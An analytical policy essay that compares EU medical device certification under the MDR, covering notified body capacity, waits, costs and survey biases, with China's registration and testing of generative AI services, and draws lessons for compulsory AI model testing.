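In 2022 the trade association MedTech Europe warned that more than 85% of over 500,000 older medical devices still lacked a new certificate, according to Citeline's *Extensive EU Medtech Regulatory Survey Reveals Scale Of MDR Hurdles*. EU lawmakers later extended the transition period.

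The European Commission has since paid for regular surveys of the notified bodies. All 53 answered the one in March 2026, so its figures don't depend on who chose to reply. The results appear in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026):

| | March 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies, including those for laboratory tests | 39 | 53 |
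| Applications so far under the device regulation | 10,818 | 32,898 |
| Certificates so far under the device regulation | 2,951 | 18,010 |

The total number of certificates grew sixfold in three years. Almost 10,000 of the applications asked for changes to existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates, so the gap between applications and certificates is not a backlog.

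Notified bodies had refused 989 applications, or about 3%, and gave reasons for roughly half of these refusals. The most common reasons were that the product fell outside the body's authorised field (30%) and that the application was incomplete (25%). A shortage of staff or other resources at the notified body accounted for only 6%.

By the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 bodies that certify devices were accepting new clients. The Austrian National Public Health Institute found in an earlier round that about 90% of their clients were small or medium-sized firms. A shortage of testing capacity was probably a serious barrier in 2022, but these figures, which exclude firms that never applied, suggest that it no longer keeps many applicants out.

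### Two accounts of the wait

The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveyed manufacturers, and 152 makers of medical devices replied. They reported much longer waits than the notified bodies did for the same date, October 2025.

| Wait | Notified bodies' answers | Manufacturers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 months from application to signed contract | 17% | 42% |
| More than 18 months from contract to a quality-system certificate | 6% | 45% |
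| More than 18 months from contract to quality-system and product certificates | 36% | 54% |

Part of the gap comes from how the institute ran the survey. For the last two rows, each notified body gave its typical time, so a body with ten certificates counted as much as one with thousands. Manufacturers with bad experiences may also have been more likely to reply. But even the notified bodies reported long times, with most giving 13 to 24 months after the contract for a firm that needs both certificates.

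Notified bodies and manufacturers also disagree about who causes the delays. In a 2025 survey, notified bodies attributed 58% of the time taken to manufacturers, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete, but 80% of manufacturers said they met the deadlines they had agreed with their notified body. Both could be right if manufacturers submit incomplete files on time.

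Adding testers wouldn't help a small firm that doesn't know what to send. Clearer instructions might shorten the wait more cheaply, as with the first makers of new kinds of device in the United States.

### Withdrawn devices and small firms

Of the 152 device makers, 73 (48%) had stopped selling some devices in the EU since 2021. Manufacturers could give more than one reason, and 46 of the 73 said a product's revenue didn't justify the cost of getting it approved again. Some withdrawals would have happened anyway, since 16 firms were replacing devices with newer ones and 14 had products at the end of their life. Only five said the withdrawals affected devices for rare conditions.

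For the 46 firms that gave a figure, a device's first product certificate cost a median of €100,000, including the manufacturer's own expenses. The average was about €195,000, and the highest was €1.3 million. The wait could easily cost more than the certificate for a small firm that expects €500,000 a year from a new device, since an 18-month delay would postpone €750,000 of sales.

The institute couldn't calculate a response rate for manufacturers because it spread the survey through trade associations, newsletters and social media. Usable replies fell from 658 in the first round to 213 in the third, including some from firms that only represent foreign manufacturers. Notified bodies had 13,619 clients for medical devices at the end of 2025, so the 152 device makers equal about 1% of that number.

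*Industry survey on the impact of the MDR and IVDR* (2025), from the trade association BVMed, drew on 245 manufacturers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. According to The FDA Group's *New MDR/IVDR Survey Finds Europe's MedTech Innovation Engine is Slowing*, the survey's sponsors concluded that the rules had led to product withdrawals and cuts in research. One sponsor, MedicalMountains, is an industry group that has lobbied for changes to the regulation. The sponsors' members deal with the rules every day, but a firm that wants weaker rules has a reason to describe the damage as severe.

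In a study for the European Commission, 69% of large companies said they had cut their product range because of the EU's new medical device rules, compared with 13% of small and medium-sized firms (RAPS, *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment*). This seems to contradict the idea that approval costs mainly hurt small firms.

But a firm with more products has more chances to drop one. If each product has an independent probability p of withdrawal, the chance that a firm with n products drops at least one is

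1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each product independently has a 3% chance of being cut, a firm with 5 products has a 14% chance of reporting at least one cut, and a firm with 40 has a 70% chance. The survey result could therefore arise even if the rules affected every product equally. The share of products or revenue each firm lost would be a better measure. Losing one of five products would also usually hurt a firm more than losing one of forty.

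Large firms have also changed their launch plans more than smaller ones. MedTech Europe surveyed 138 device makers in 2024 and found that the EU had become a less common choice for a first launch, down 33% among large manufacturers and 19% among small and medium-sized ones (Law, 2025, *New report reveals ongoing industry challenges around EU's IVDR and MDR compliance*). Large firms can probably move a launch to the United States more easily, so the smaller change among small firms doesn't prove that they found the rules easier to bear.

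Entry by new products looks weak. Manufacturers in the institute's survey had certificates covering 49,671 devices, counted by catalogue number, and only 6% of these were new to the EU market under the regulation. They classed 16 as novel. Much of the testers' time has evidently gone into re-examining products already on sale. Without a similar count from before 2021, though, we can't tell how many new devices the rules prevented.

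### Patient safety and the latest reform

A withdrawn device isn't necessarily a loss to patients. The EU tightened its rules after a scandal over the French company PIP, which had filled breast implants with industrial silicone even though a German notified body had certified its quality system.

Some answers in the manufacturers' survey suggest that the new rules require evidence that should have existed already. One firm said it was hard to find clinical assessments for devices that had been on the market for more than 30 years. Another lacked enough clinical data on its high-risk implants. Such devices may be safe, but doctors and patients have little evidence that they are. Only one of the 73 firms that withdrew products mentioned a recall or safety concern, though firms may be reluctant to admit to one.

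These surveys measure costs to manufacturers in detail but don't measure injuries to patients, so they can't show whether the regulation has done more harm than good. A useful study would compare injury rates for similar devices before and after certification under the new rules, including devices that manufacturers withdrew.

Lawmakers are relaxing the regulation without that evidence. The Commission proposed a reform on December 16, 2025. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, it would put some devices in lower risk classes, remove the fixed five-year recertification cycle, create special routes for breakthrough devices and make notified bodies' timetables more predictable. The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full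 Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

On December 3, the day of the committee's vote, the German association TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks. Firms with many existing certificates would save the most from ending fixed recertification, while the breakthrough routes and predictable timetables would help newcomers more.

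### China's registration of AI services

China's rules for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A provider must assess the service's security and register it through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It must also register its algorithm with the central CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

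The provider can do the security assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. Regulators then review the results and can test the service. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, and more than half of them concern political and other prohibited content or discrimination. The assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

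These tests mainly cover what a model says, whereas CAISI and UK AISI look for dangerous abilities. A small firm can fairly cheaply adapt an existing model and train it to refuse the forbidden questions, but would find it much harder to show that a powerful new model can't help someone break into a hospital's computers.

The first approvals became public on August 31, 2023, when Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone. The start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and MiniMax announced approvals at the same time, so small firms were approved alongside large ones even in the first group.

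The number of registered services has grown quickly since then. The 2023 total comes from Cui (2025), the 2024 totals from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures come from the CAC's notice of November 20, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026).

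| Date | Registered services | New services per month since the previous date | Applications built on registered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 50 | 955 |

More than a thousand approvals make it hard to argue that compulsory testing simply blocks entry. DeepSeek is on the list of approved services, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and it became one of the best-known AI developers in the world under these rules. The pace of approvals has also risen each year, so the regulators don't seem to have reached their capacity.

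The list is a poor measure of competition, however. It counts services, and a large company can register several. It doesn't show how many people use each one, so a few large companies could still have most of the customers. Registrations are also concentrated in Beijing, which had about 30% of the national total in January, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). That share may reflect where AI companies are more than where approval is easiest.

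Waiting times are unknown because the notices from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) report completed registrations without application dates. The totals count a start-up that waited a year the same as a large company that waited a month. The notices also omit the number of refusals.

Small firms have an easier route, because a company that builds its product on a registered model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) can register with its local office instead of completing the full national process. Local registrations grew faster than full registrations in 2026. This route lowers the cost of entry for application makers, but it also gives them a reason to buy from developers that already have approval.

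Some cities also subsidise AI companies. Shanghai's economic commission offers vouchers for computing power, outside models and training data in *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). These vouchers aren't specifically for registration or reserved for small firms.

Many companies probably offer AI products without following the rules. The law-firm newsletter *人工智能月刊* (植德律师事务所, 2026) reports that a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. That total may include violations other than missing approval, but it is over six times the number of services and applications on the official lists. Some companies may therefore have entered China's AI market outside the approval system.

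### Capacity, cost and entry compared

| | European medical devices | Chinese AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Notified bodies, which the manufacturer pays | The provider or an assessor it hires, with a review by regulators |
| What does approval cost? | A median of €100,000 for a first product certificate | No official figure |
| How long does it take? | Usually 13 to 24 months after the contract for both certificates | No official figure |
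| Who gets an easier route? | Makers of legacy devices, which can stay on sale | Makers of applications that use a registered model |

China probably approves services faster mainly because its tests take less work to carry out. European notified bodies had about 4,900 full-time staff assessing products at the end of 2025, and the total number of certificates for devices and laboratory tests rose by about 6,700 in the year to February 2026. That is roughly nine months of one person's work for each added certificate, although the same staff also handle changes and monitor existing products. At that rate, examining 50 AI services a month would take about 440 people. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and they ran short of time when testing GPT-6 Astra.

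A compulsory AI test of similar depth could therefore create a queue if it covered every developer. Testing only the most capable models would avoid this. A deadline, like the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409, stops a shortage of testers from delaying a launch indefinitely. But an overworked tester could then let a model through unexamined, so a government that relied on deadlines would also need to pay for enough staff.

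Copying Europe's treatment of legacy devices would be risky, because leading developers could keep selling their existing models while start-ups waited. Testing new products from small firms first would reduce this advantage without requiring more testers.

### Firms that the surveys never reach

A firm that closed or gave up on a product before applying can't appear in China's register, and it is unlikely to answer a survey of manufacturers. Every notified body surveyed responded, but they only know about firms that contacted them.

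The resulting error can be large. Suppose a market had 200 small firms before a new rule, and the rule drove out 60 of them. If 18 of the remaining 140 cut their product range, a survey of those 140 would show 13% of small firms affected, the same share as in the study for the Commission. The true share would be 78 out of 200, or 39%.

Surveys can also exaggerate the harm, since firms with complaints have more reason to reply. The two errors bias the results in opposite directions. Nobody knows which is larger in the European surveys, and asking more surviving firms the same questions wouldn't settle it.

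Researchers could instead list every firm in the market before a rule takes effect and follow them all through company registers, including those that close. They would need to compare them with firms in a similar market without the rule, because many start-ups fail anyway. New firms are harder to count. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, while the CAC's totals rose by only 240 services and 163 applications. Most of those companies probably don't offer a public service that needs registration, but some may have decided that registering wasn't worth it. A government that introduced compulsory AI tests could ask new AI companies about this when they incorporate, before the ones that give up become hard to trace.
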